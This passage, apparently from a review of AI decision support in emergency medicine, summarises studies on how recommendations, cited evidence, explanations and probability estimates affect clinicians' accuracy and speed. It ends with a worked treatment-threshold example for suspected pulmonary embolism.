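Leaving more of the reasoning to doctors might protect them from bad advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues tested this in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), with 228 American critical care physicians and six complex sepsis cases. For each patient, physicians chose among 14 to 16 plans that combined fluids with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experts had rated every plan in advance. One group saw the single treatment that a real AI model ranked highest, another saw two or three options to consider, and another saw up to three options to avoid. Everyone also decided at least one case without advice.

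Physicians chose a top-rated plan most often when given a single recommendation, the most directive format, contrary to what earlier research had suggested. They did so in 56.3% of decisions with this format, 47.9% with options to consider, 42.9% with options to avoid and 47.1% with no advice. The difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the single recommendation and no advice could be (p = 0.077).

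The result is surprising because the recommendations were mostly poor. Physicians who always followed them would have chosen a top-rated plan only 31.8% of the time. Many did better by choosing a similar plan, for example by accepting the suggested fluids but changing the vasopressors. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a recommendation the physicians disagreed with made them reassess the patient, while lists of options took attention away from the patient. This is plausible, but only seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder. The single recommendation also misled some physicians. With it, physicians chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was bad.

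These results may not apply to a resuscitation. The physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case to plan the next four hours of treatment, and they could adjust a bad recommendation by changing the amount of fluid or vasopressor. A trauma leader who reads "insert a chest drain" can only follow the recommendation or reject it.

### Making clinicians think first

Cognitive forcing means interrupting quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision. Clinicians already do this with checklists and diagnostic time-outs, which are pauses to ask what else might be wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some workers had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, some had to answer before seeing it and could then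 revise their answer, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

Cognitive forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions on meals they would have judged better alone. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was greater for those who enjoy mental effort, so in a hospital, cognitive forcing might help the most reflective staff more than the colleagues who need it most.

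Cognitive forcing also takes time, which is short in an emergency. For the trauma team that Fitzgerald and colleagues studied, a 30-second wait would take up more than 40% of the average time between critical decisions. Asking clinicians for their own answer first should add less delay when they would have formed one anyway, as experienced clinicians often do. But people who have already answered may become less willing to accept correct advice.

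Swaroop and colleagues measured this cost in time and accuracy. Their online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by working through a set of logical rules. The AI named the best medicine in 60% of puzzles, an acceptable but inferior one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. Participants saw its advice, with a short explanation, either immediately or after giving their own answer. Some also worked against a clock that recommended no more than 60 seconds per puzzle. These are the results for the main groups in the second of two experiments, which had 316 participants:

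| Time pressure | AI advice | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Followed inferior or wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 66% | 86 | – |
| No | Before answering | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No | After answering | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Yes | None | 51% | 44 | – |
| Yes | Before answering | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Yes | After answering | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Without time pressure, the timing of the advice made little difference. Under time pressure, seeing the advice first saved people 14 seconds per puzzle, but they followed inferior or wrong advice more often. Accuracy was still about the same, perhaps partly because the scoring gave half a point for an acceptable but inferior medicine. Mistakes in real emergencies can have far worse consequences. Whether saving 14 seconds justifies following bad advice more often depends on how quickly the patient is deteriorating and how much harm the wrong treatment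 would do.

The first experiment, with 159 participants, did not find a clear rise in over-reliance under time pressure. The same people worked both with and without time pressure, and after working under it, they kept their faster habits when it was removed. If clinicians do the same, a simulation without time pressure may still capture some of its effects, because participants bring their habits from a busy department.

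Swaroop and colleagues also found that some people consistently over-relied on the advice more than others. On hard puzzles under time pressure, these people were right 55% of the time when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others were about as accurate either way, and faster when the advice came first. Software could therefore delay its advice only for the people and cases that need it. The evidence for this comes from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers had set the difficulty of the puzzles themselves, whereas a trauma team often discovers that a case is hard only when the first treatment fails.

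Asking physicians to answer before seeing a language model's analysis showed no clear advantage when the model was usually right. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 physicians complex written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw its analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% afterwards, and chance could explain the difference between the groups' final scores. Those who saw the analysis first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score closest to treatment. The model alone scored higher than either group, so physicians had relatively few model errors to catch by thinking independently. Cases took more than ten minutes on average, so the trial is weak evidence about decisions made in seconds.

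The trial also revealed an unexpected problem with asking language models for a second opinion. Physicians in the answer-first group pasted their own answers into the model along with the case. The model was instructed to analyze the case independently before considering the physicians' answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced its analysis anyway. A second opinion that echoes the first can give a doctor false confidence in a mistake. Software could avoid this by generating its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer.

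### The trauma experiment

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* is closer to real emergencies than the puzzles because it tested trained clinicians on trauma cases against a countdown. The 35 participants came from six American health systems, with 20 from surgery (mostly residents), ten from emergency medicine and five from critical care. The researchers excluded one participant's decisions from the analysis because that person had trouble viewing the videos.

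Each clinician assessed 12 injured children, based on real patients. A voice gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings, while a screen showed the vital signs. The voice spoke for 91 seconds on average, and clinicians had until 30 seconds after it stopped to say which interventions the child needed. The researchers scored their answers on blood transfusion and neurosurgery, which gave 816 decisions. They had chosen children for whom at least one of these decisions was borderline. For transfusion, the correct answer was the one two physicians had independently reached from the patient's records. For neurosurgery, it was whether the child had actually had an operation, so that answer partly reflects the surgeons' judgement at the time.

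Every clinician worked under three conditions. Three cases had no AI support. In three more, a display gathered the findings as the voice reported them, marked the abnormal ones and used colour to show whether vital signs were getting better or worse. In the other six, when the voice stopped, the same display added a risk estimate and a recommendation on each intervention. The researchers simulated the AI. They wrote its recommendations from the known correct answers and made a quarter of them wrong, always on borderline decisions.

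| AI support | Decisions | Correct, if answered during the report | Correct, if answered after it | Odds ratio against no support (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 204 | 56% | 55% | – |
| Information | 204 | 55% | 65% | 1.26 (0.79–1.98) |
| Information and recommendation | 408 | 64% | 68% | 1.80 (1.21–2.70) |

Most final answers came during the report, so overall accuracy was about 56% without support and about 65% with information and a recommendation. With information alone, it was probably a little under 60%. After adjustment for differences in the clinicians and cases, the odds of a correct decision (the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones) were 1.8 times as high with information and a recommendation as with no support (odds ratio 1.80, p = 0.01). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the smaller improvement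 with information alone.

The direct comparison between the two displays does not establish that the recommendation made the difference. Adding a recommendation to the information gave an odds ratio of 1.44, with a confidence interval from 0.96 to 2.14, so the true effect could have been large or close to zero.

Neither display measurably delayed clinicians' first or final answers, but the experiment could not have detected every delay. Clinicians mostly answered while still listening, so they could glance at the screen without losing time, whereas a real trauma leader would have to look away from the patient or the team.

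### How much the recommendations contributed

Clinicians often answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. This happened in 103 of the 306 decisions with a correct recommendation and 31 of the 102 with an incorrect one, so clinicians made about a third of the decisions in this condition without the advice that was meant to distinguish it.

Clinicians who did see a correct recommendation often kept their own answer. In 66 decisions, they had already chosen a wrong answer when the correct recommendation appeared, and they changed only 15 of these to the right one. Another 29 times, they had not yet answered and then chose correctly. But 18 times, they chose a wrong answer after seeing a correct recommendation, sometimes replacing a right one. Wrong recommendations rarely misled clinicians. Of the 71 they saw, at most eight could have led to a wrong answer, because in all the other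 wrong decisions the clinician had already chosen that answer.

If following the recommendations had produced the improvement, clinicians should have been more accurate when the recommendations were right than when they were wrong. The researchers detected no difference (p = 0.47), but with only 102 incorrect recommendations, nearly a third of which clinicians never saw, they could have missed a moderate effect.

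The hardest result to explain is that clinicians in the recommendation condition were more accurate even before a recommendation appeared. Of the final answers they chose during the report, 64% were correct, compared with 55% in the information-only condition. The two displays were identical up to that point, so seeing a recommendation cannot have improved these answers.

Chance could account for much of this gap. The recommendation condition had about 330 of these early answers and the information-only condition had at most 204. A gap of nine percentage points is close to the largest that chance would produce between groups of that size. The same clinicians and cases also appear repeatedly, so chance could produce a larger gap than the number of answers suggests.

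No clinician saw the same child under two conditions, so some of the children in the recommendation condition may have been easier to assess. The main analysis adjusted for differences between cases, but the percentages for early answers are unadjusted.

Selection is another possible explanation. The percentages count only final answers, so if a clinician chose wrongly during the report and corrected the answer when the recommendation appeared, it counted as a late answer and the early mistake was not counted. There were only 16 such corrections, including one made after a wrong recommendation. Counting every answer that clinicians later changed as it stood during the report would lower the 64% by only one or two points. Clinicians who had learned to expect a recommendation might also have answered the easy questions immediately and waited on the hard ones, which would have made their early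 answers look more accurate without improving their judgement.

The recommendations probably helped sometimes, but they are unlikely to explain most of the improvement. The 16 corrections are about 4% of the 408 decisions, before subtracting the answers that clinicians changed from right to wrong. The unadjusted gap in accuracy between this condition and no support was about nine points. Recommendations may also have helped some clinicians who had not yet answered, but we cannot tell from the experiment what they would have chosen alone.

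Recommendations might still help. Someone who always followed the simulated AI would have been right 75% of the time, about ten percentage points more often than the clinicians who had access to it. But a real model might not reach 75% on borderline cases, where the findings conflict.

### When the advice should appear

The software would often have had to advise these clinicians much earlier to influence them. In about half of the decisions, they chose a first answer after the ambulance report and the first hospital vital signs but before the examination findings. In 44 of the 408 transfusion decisions, they had answered by the time they heard how the injury happened. They changed their first answer in only 11% of all decisions.

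This creates a trade-off between accuracy and time. Early advice can prevent a team from pursuing the wrong diagnosis, but it is based on few findings. A recommendation to transfuse the motorcyclist would be premature if based only on his first readings, and more reliable after the team has done the ultrasound and listened to his breath sounds. By then, however, the leader may already have ordered blood, and the advice could affect her decision only if she changed her mind.

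The trade-off is less severe for software that reads scans, because it can finish its analysis before the doctor opens the image. In a resuscitation, software receives most findings at the same time as the team, or later if someone has to enter them. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* therefore suggests organising information throughout the emergency and adding a recommendation once there are enough findings to support it. But if slow decisions are harming patients, the recommendation may have to come before the clinicians reach their own decision.

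The right time to show advice also depends on how easily the team can reverse the action. Advice to warn the blood bank can come early, because a false alarm does little harm if the team cancels it before anyone prepares blood. Opening a patient's skull is much harder to reverse, so advice to do it needs stronger evidence.

Software could also help clinicians decide whether to wait. When a doctor is considering neurosurgery before a brain scan, the software could estimate how likely the scan is to change the recommendation, how long it will take and how the patient's condition may change in the meantime. Mastrianni and her colleagues propose this kind of support but did not test it. It would require a model that can predict the effects of waiting, which is harder than predicting who needs surgery.

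### What the clinicians thought

Eighteen of the 35 clinicians said they had considered the recommendations, while 12 said they had ignored them. As a group, they preferred information with recommendations to no support, but they had no clear preference between the two displays.

An emergency physician found disagreement with the AI useful even when the AI was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". A senior surgeon found it "discomfiting" and said the recommendations led to second-guessing. The surgeon trusted colleagues because their training was familiar, but had no comparable reason to trust the software. A surgical resident worried that junior doctors would be afraid to contradict the AI, and others feared legal trouble if they overrode it.

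These differences could cause problems in a real trauma bay, where several people may look at the same screen. A recommendation could help them agree on a plan, or it could divide them if the surgeon dismisses it and the emergency physician wants to follow it. The experiment tested clinicians one at a time, so it cannot show which would happen more often.

Participants had fewer worries about information synthesis, which the same resident described as "pretty objective". That trust may be misplaced, since a display can highlight the wrong finding or make incomplete information look complete. The displays in the experiment showed the findings the team had collected but did not mark the ones still missing. A leader who sees no chest abnormality on such a screen may not realise that nobody has listened to the patient's chest. Listing that examination as "not done" would take one line and could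 prevent the mistake.

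## Presenting retrieved evidence and explanations

A display of findings can show a team what it knows about the patient, but not what guidelines and research recommend. To find out, clinicians increasingly ask a language model that uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search fetches documents and the model answers from them, usually with citations. OpenEvidence is the most widely used tool for such questions in the United States. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports an analysis of 271 million queries that 952,008 clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence. About 70% of the surgeons' queries were about non-surgical topics, where they are probably less able to recognise a wrong answer.

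These tools are popular partly because clinicians have little time to look things up. *Automated text summarisation and evidence-based medicine* (2017) describes time as the most commonly cited obstacle to using evidence, since finding and appraising studies can take hours or days. Emergency physicians interviewed about critical appraisal, or judging how far to trust a study, also named lack of time as a barrier to learning it. A doctor treating a bleeding patient has no time to read a trial report, so she has to rely on someone else's appraisal or on software.

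Software does not always save time. Ejaz, Tsui and Patel compared ten hospital clinicians using an AI-supported guideline search with ten using the hospital intranet. The AI group ran fewer searches, but each took 43 seconds longer on average, a long delay in a resuscitation. The groups were small and differed in experience, and the AI search engine did not yet include a language model.

### From a question to a cited answer

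Suppose the motorcyclist takes a blood thinner, and a junior doctor asks how to treat severe bleeding in someone on that drug. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a dermatology system, CORA, in enough detail to show what a similar system would do with this question.

A language model turns the question into a search query. It chooses which collections of documents to search and may split the question into two or three narrower ones. The system then converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares this with the lists already computed for every passage in those collections, and fetches the 50 closest passages. The language model checks whether these passages contain enough to answer the question. If not, it identifies what is missing, rewrites the query and searches again,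 for up to three rounds.

A second model ranks all the passages by relevance, and the system selects the top ten. The system gives the question and these passages to the model that writes the answer, with instructions to use only these passages and to list the numbers of the ones it used. This list becomes the citations, but the model generates it along with the answer, so a citation is not an independent record of where the answer came from.

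Each step can fail in its own way. The last column of this table is a judgement, not a measurement, of what a clinician could notice.

| Step | Example of a failure | Could a clinician notice in 30 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The search leaves out the blood-thinning drug | Yes, if the screen lists the patient facts used in the search |
| Search | The collection contains only an outdated guideline | Only if the screen gives the date and she knows of a newer one |
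| Ranking | A study of planned surgery ranks above studies of trauma | Yes, if the screen names the population |
| Passage selection | The model receives a dose but not the next paragraph, which lists exceptions | No, unless she already knows the exceptions |
| Generation | "Consider giving" becomes "give" | Yes, if the original sentence is next to the answer |
| Citation | The source concerns the right drug but does not support the dose | Sometimes, if the passage is short |

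Many of these checks are quick only if the designer has put the right line on the screen. Missing information is harder to notice, because an answer can read fluently even when it leaves out an exception. Designers can reduce this risk by limiting what the software can search. *Clean & Clear* (2025) describes a chatbot that answers only from a hospital's own guidelines, which should prevent it from recommending another hospital's protocol, although it would still repeat any mistake in the local guideline.

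An answer can quote a guideline accurately and still harm the patient if the guideline is outdated. *Introducing Answered with Evidence* (2025) proposes evaluating separately whether an answer is correct, whether evidence supports it, and whether its citations are faithful to their sources.

Searches also often find too little. CORA classified its evidence as sufficient for only 45.5% of 4,855 exam-style questions and 43.8% of 998 questions based on recent case reports. Its library was fairly small, and a larger one would probably provide enough evidence more often. Chanda and colleagues report accuracy only for the questions where the search succeeded.

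On those questions, retrieval helped weak models much more than strong ones. It raised the accuracy of Gemma 3, the weakest model tested, by 8.6 percentage points on the exam-style questions and 22.7 points on the recent cases. GPT-5, the strongest, gained 0.3 and 3.4 points. For a strong model, the main benefit of retrieval may be that clinicians can check the answer, which helps little if they have no time to check it.

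### Two tests on emergency cases

*Impact of an Evidence-Based Large Language Model (LLM) Diagnostic Decision Support System* (Ahn, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in South Korea with 118 doctors who had worked in an emergency department within the previous three years. One group received AI suggestions with a rationale, another received suggestions without one, and a third worked without AI. The doctors read three written cases, about sudden worsening of chronic kidney disease, chronic obstructive lung disease and Crohn's disease, and gave three main diagnoses and three alternatives for each. Emergency medicine faculty rated the diagnoses for appropriateness on a five-point scale.

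Doctors with AI averaged 4.07 and doctors without it averaged 3.99 (p = 0.046). This difference of 0.08 points is very small, and it may be less certain than the p-value suggests because each doctor gave up to 18 diagnoses and answers from the same doctor tend to be alike. Two authors list the company AvoMD as an affiliation, and the trial tested a tool called Ask Avo.

In the trial by Ahn and colleagues, making the references visible had no significant effect on doctors' trust, satisfaction or willingness to accept the AI's recommendations. The paper gives no separate appropriateness score for the doctors who saw the rationale, so it does not show whether the rationale improved their diagnoses. The trial also could not show whether a rationale helps doctors catch mistakes, because faculty had reviewed the suggestions and found all of them either consistent with guidelines or clinically valid.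 About 46% were clinically valid but lacked direct guideline support, so a doctor who rejected every suggestion without that support would lose some correct ones.

*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) describes a triage system from Hong Kong, where nurses sort patients into five categories, from critical (immediate treatment) to non-urgent (a wait of up to three hours). The system summarises the nurse's note and selects up to two relevant sections of the local triage guideline. It then predicts which specialty will treat the patient and searches 3,000 earlier visits for similar cases. The language model proposes a category three times, based on the patient's clinical risk, the guideline and the past cases respectively. It reconciles these proposals into a final category, with a written explanation and a high, medium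 or low confidence label.

Wong and Wong tested the system on 236 past visits for which senior nurses had agreed on the right category. It chose that category 80.2% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the same model without retrieval. Most of the benefit came from overestimating urgency less often. When Wong and Wong grouped the categories into three levels of urgency, the system overestimated urgency for 30 patients, compared with 68 without retrieval, and underestimated it for three, compared with four.

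The system also did better than the original triage nurses when Wong and Wong looked at the patients' outcomes. Of 130 patients who turned out to have life-threatening illness or to need substantial treatment or admission, the system had placed 124 in the three most urgent categories, and the nurses had placed 117. But the comparison favours the system, because the nurses had to question and examine patients in a working department, while the system received the nurses' finished notes.

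Nobody used the system to treat patients, so the study cannot show whether its explanations would have helped nurses or misled them. Past cases may also be least helpful in rare emergencies, because only 94 of the 3,000 visits in the database were critical and the closest match to an unusual critical patient may not be very close. The system took about a minute per case, too slow to guide the first response to a critical patient. Wong and Wong suggest using it alongside nurse triage to flag patients whose category looks wrong.

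### How citations change doctors' minds

Chanda and colleagues tested what doctors do when they read the sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

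The physicians rated only 60.6% of the cited passages as supportive. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supportive passage, CORA's answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. Apparent support is therefore useful but incomplete evidence that an answer is right. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and the percentages imply that CORA answered about 24 of these wrongly, including about 11 where the answer appeared to have support. A doctor who trusted every answer with apparent support would accept nearly half of CORA's mistakes, and if she rejected all other answers, she would also discard about 25 correct ones.

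Apparent support had a large association with what physicians did when they disagreed with CORA:

| Disagreement | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The bottom row is worrying because these physicians abandoned the right answer in 15 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support the wrong one. Chanda and colleagues think such sources are often about the right disease or drug but lack the specific evidence needed to settle the question.

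The numbers are small, however, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who had already begun to doubt her own answer may have rated the passage more generously because she was persuaded, rather than being persuaded by the passage. The study also had no group without citations, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the question again.

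The study probably encouraged more careful reading than an emergency would, because physicians had to rate every passage and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. The session was meant to take 20 to 30 minutes, or up to about 110 seconds per question. In Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, 12 clinicians worked through complex written cases with AI tools. They tended to scan the model's output for a single cue that confirmed what they thought, then move on.

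A citation may reassure people even if they never open it. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which even randomly chosen citations increased non-experts' trust in a model's answers. Reading the source may not be enough to protect people from being misled. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which well-written but fabricated abstracts convinced acute care doctors to act on them. This is a secondary account, so it is weaker evidence than the CORA study.

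### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Unlike a citation, an explanation is meant to show why the software gave its answer. Regulatory guidance has suggested that explanations could reduce the harm from biased models. MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* describes an influential early test of this idea, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some saw only the AI's predictions, and others also saw an explanation based on the chest X-ray.

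In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed patients correctly 73% of the time without AI. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. The researchers had tried to make the bias obvious by using explanations that showed the model focusing on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. They expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the model, but the clinicians mostly did not. The clinicians took part through an online survey, and people with more training in AI might have understood the explanations better.

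Explanations in ordinary language might be easier to use, but newer results conflict. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice based on more than one type of data. Written explanations increased agreement with correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The explanations seem to have made people slightly more willing to agree with the AI, without making them better at recognising when it was wrong.

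*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model helped people judge an AI's answers to questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. With explanations, people agreed with correct answers 89.2% of the time and recovered from wrong ones 47.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% when they saw only the AI's answer.

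One plausible reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the reasoning. In an emergency, explanations are probably most useful when they refer to something the clinician can see, hear or measure immediately, such as breath sounds. But even on the LSAT, people given explanations failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes.

More elaborate explanations aren't necessarily better. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Interpreting Multivariate Physiological Time Series* (Gabrielli, Velardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of Vivaldi, a system that explains emergency patients' vital signs. Vivaldi divides the work among AI agents, which are language models with different roles. One prepares the triage data, another proposes diagnoses and a third criticises them. A fourth writes code for calculations and charts, and a fifth combines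 the results into an explanation. Six clinical experts completed 109 reviews of explanations from the agents and from the same models answering a single prompt.

The agents raised the relevance score of explanations from 87.0 to 97.4 out of 100 for models that answer directly, but it fell from 95.5 to 81.0 for models that reason at length before answering. Each combination of the five models and two methods had only about 11 reviews, so chance could explain many of the differences between individual models.

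The agents' advantage was clearer for arithmetic. When models estimated patients' mean arterial pressure without running code, they were off by about 10 to 12 mmHg on average. Running code reduced the error to zero. A clinician would have trouble spotting such an error in an otherwise sensible paragraph.

The experts' ratings are also a poor guide to safety. With a single prompt, the models placed none of the most urgent patients in the top triage category, and the agents placed only 30% of them there. Yet experts gave the single-prompt explanations about 91 out of 100 for trust. A model can therefore write explanations that experts trust while being unable to recognise the sickest patients. The experts did not necessarily overlook those mistakes, because the ratings and the triage test may not have covered the same patients. Gabrielli and colleagues did not test whether the explanations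 helped anyone catch an error.

They were also slow to produce. With GPT 5.2, the agents averaged 478 seconds (nearly eight minutes) per case, partly because they repeatedly had to correct invalid code.

### Errors in summaries of patient records

Sometimes the evidence a clinician needs is in the patient's own record. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department. Only 33% of its summaries had no errors. Inaccurate statements appeared in 10%, hallucinations (information the model invented) in 42%, and omissions of relevant clinical information in 47%. Most errors had little potential for harm. The average harm score was 0.57 out of 7, and only three errors scored 4 or higher, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible.

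Inaccuracies and hallucinations were most common in the summaries' treatment plans, while omissions were concentrated in the patient's history and examination findings. A doctor who treated the patient may spot an invented plan, but one meeting the patient for the first time, who needs the summary most, has no way of knowing that it left out an abnormal finding.

GPT-4 is an old model, so these rates are a poor estimate of how often current models make mistakes. They would also be easier to interpret alongside error rates for doctors, who leave things out of their summaries too. *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department* makes this kind of comparison. Twenty-one emergency physicians evaluated pairs of one-line summaries for 99 visits, one by a physician and one by a language model, without knowing which was which. In a newer evaluation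 of a related problem, physicians judged that about 39% of the passages CORA cited did not support its answers.

### What to put on the screen

This research suggests several rules for presenting evidence to a clinician in a hurry. Most are inferred from related findings, because the studies did not test them separately in emergency clinicians.

Putting the answer first is the easiest rule to justify, although the support comes from clinicians' preferences and behaviour, not from tests of their decisions. *Automated text summarisation and evidence-based medicine* reports that physicians want concise answers that tell them specifically what to do. Rahdari's participants disliked having to open nested layers of information. This rule covers the order of text on the screen, not whether to show the answer before clinicians have formed their own view.

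Below the answer, the screen should show one line of support that the clinician can check. The exact sentence from the guideline is better than the model's paraphrase, because she can see whether it matches the answer. This too rests only on argument, and the CORA results are a reason for caution. A clinician looking for one confirming cue may accept a sentence that is on the right topic but doesn't establish the answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing labels that distinguish sources that establish the answer from those that are only on the same topic. Someone would have to check the labels, since a wrong one could make a bad citation even more convincing.

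Another line could list the patient facts used in the search, so that the junior doctor notices at once if the blood-thinning drug is missing. Most of the 19 physicians surveyed for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* wanted to see the patient information behind the software's advice. This supports listing the facts, but the survey did not test whether doing so prevents errors.

The source's date and population are also worth including, because a clinician can read "adults having planned surgery, 2014" in a second and see that it may not apply to the motorcyclist. The CORA study did not test this, because it hid the names of guidelines and textbooks to keep their reputation from influencing the ratings. OpenEvidence grades the papers it cites from A, for rigorous systematic reviews, to D, which can include animal research, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality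 grading to AI*. Clinicians can read a grade quickly, but even a grade A paper doesn't help them if the model misreports its findings.

The argument for showing contrary evidence is that a doctor who sees only supporting sources cannot know that experts disagree. The Hong Kong system could do this easily because it already generates separate triage categories from the guideline and from past cases. But this rule is also supported only by argument, and some evidence suggests it could backfire. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, giving people separate advice from each type of data made them less likely to override the AI when it was wrong, perhaps because separate pieces of advice look like independent confirmation when they agree. In an emergency, it may be better to show a second source only when it would change the treatment.

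Finally, the software should indicate when it has found nothing. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) reports that nearly 80% of care decisions lack high-quality evidence because no study addresses the specific question. A system that always produces a cited answer will therefore often cite something that does not quite apply. The argument for an explicit "nothing found" message is strong, but the CORA study did not test it, because physicians saw only questions for which the search had succeeded.

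A hurried reader could take "nothing found" to mean that a treatment is safe or that no evidence exists. It would be better for the software to state what it searched and what it did not find. A doctor who reads "no guideline found for pregnant trauma patients" knows to call an obstetrician, but she might not if the software substituted the guideline for other adults without indicating the change.

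## Presenting estimates for several possible scenarios

Guidelines cover how to treat a blood clot in the lungs or a torn aorta, but they don't establish which one a particular patient has. A doctor needs scenario estimates for that, meaning a probability or predicted outcome for each possible diagnosis or treatment.

Suppose a 60-year-old man collapses with chest pain and low blood pressure. He may have a pulmonary embolism, which doctors can treat with a drug that dissolves clots. Or he may have an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, in which case the same drug could make him bleed to death. The doctor has a few minutes to decide whether to give the drug.

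### Three numbers that look alike

Software could show a clinician "embolism 60%", "risk of death 22%" or "survival with treatment 81%". These percentages all describe the same patient, and they are easy to confuse on a small screen.

The probability of embolism describes what is wrong with the patient now. The risk of death is a forecast under usual care, meaning the mix of treatments similar patients received in the past. That risk may be low only because those patients were treated promptly, so a low figure is no reason to withhold the drug. To choose, the doctor needs the patient's expected survival with and without it.

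Doctors already make such estimates in their heads. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a study protocol, cites surveys suggesting that doctors choose drugs according to how likely they think each outcome is, and considerable evidence that they have trouble judging those probabilities. Good estimates from software could therefore improve treatment, but estimates of a treatment's effects are the hardest to get right.

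### Why past patients can mislead

Doctors had reasons for treating some past patients and not others, and those reasons often affected who survived. In this invented example, a hospital gave a drug for low blood pressure to half of 200 patients in shock:

| | Severe shock | Mild shock | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the drug | 32 of 80 died (40%) | 1 of 20 died (5%) | 33 of 100 died |
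| Did not receive it | 10 of 20 died (50%) | 8 of 80 died (10%) | 18 of 100 died |

The drug lowered mortality in both severe and mild shock. But doctors gave it mostly to the sickest patients, so a model that learned only from the death rates for both groups combined would predict that the drug nearly doubles the risk of death.

Comparing patients of similar severity fixes the problem here, but only because the hospital recorded severity. If doctors chose whom to treat partly by who looked grey and sweaty, and didn't record it, no analysis of the records can fully correct for that. The records must also include similar patients who received each treatment. Doctors avoid giving clot-dissolving drugs once they know about a dissection, so there are few past cases for estimating the drugs' effects on people who have one. These are causal assumptions, and more data of the same kind won't prove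 them. A randomised trial avoids the first problem because chance decides who is treated, but a trial of patients with confirmed embolism gives no estimate for people who turn out to have something else.

The model behind the sepsis recommendations described earlier depends on such assumptions. It was trained on the records of 21,065 patients. For each new patient, it finds the most similar past patients, estimates the risk of death in hospital under 12 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, and ranks the combinations. Sivaraman and colleagues tested it on the records of 6,928 other patients, using a score that combined survival with changes in how ill patients were. Overall, its recommendations scored 2.97 points higher than the original doctors' decisions (95% CI 1.22 to 4.61).

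In complex cases, where the viable treatments varied widely, the advantage disappeared and the recommendations scored 1.43 points lower than the doctors' decisions. That deficit could be due to chance, but the drop relative to other cases is less likely to be (p = 0.026). The model did not do clearly worse for patients who were simply sicker. Estimates that are good on average can therefore be poor for the patients whose treatment is hardest to choose. Even the good average is weaker evidence than a trial, because the scoring method also assumes that the records capture the doctors' reasons.

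### Treating before the diagnosis is certain

A treatment threshold is the probability of disease above which treating gives a better expected result than not treating. When there is only one alternative diagnosis, the formula is:

threshold = harm / (harm + benefit)

Benefit is the gain in survival for patients who have the disease, and harm is the loss for patients who don't. These are invented survival figures for the man who collapsed:

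| Cause | Survival with the drug | Survival without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 85% | 70% | +15 points |
| Aortic dissection | 20% | 60% | −40 points |
| Other causes | 93% | 95% | −2 points |

If the doctor has ruled out dissection, the threshold for treating embolism is 2 / (2 + 15), or about 12%. If dissection is the only alternative, the threshold is 40 / (40 + 15), or about 73%. A 60% probability of embolism would justify giving the drug in the first case but not in the second.

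With all three causes still possible, she can multiply each difference by the probability of its cause and add the results:

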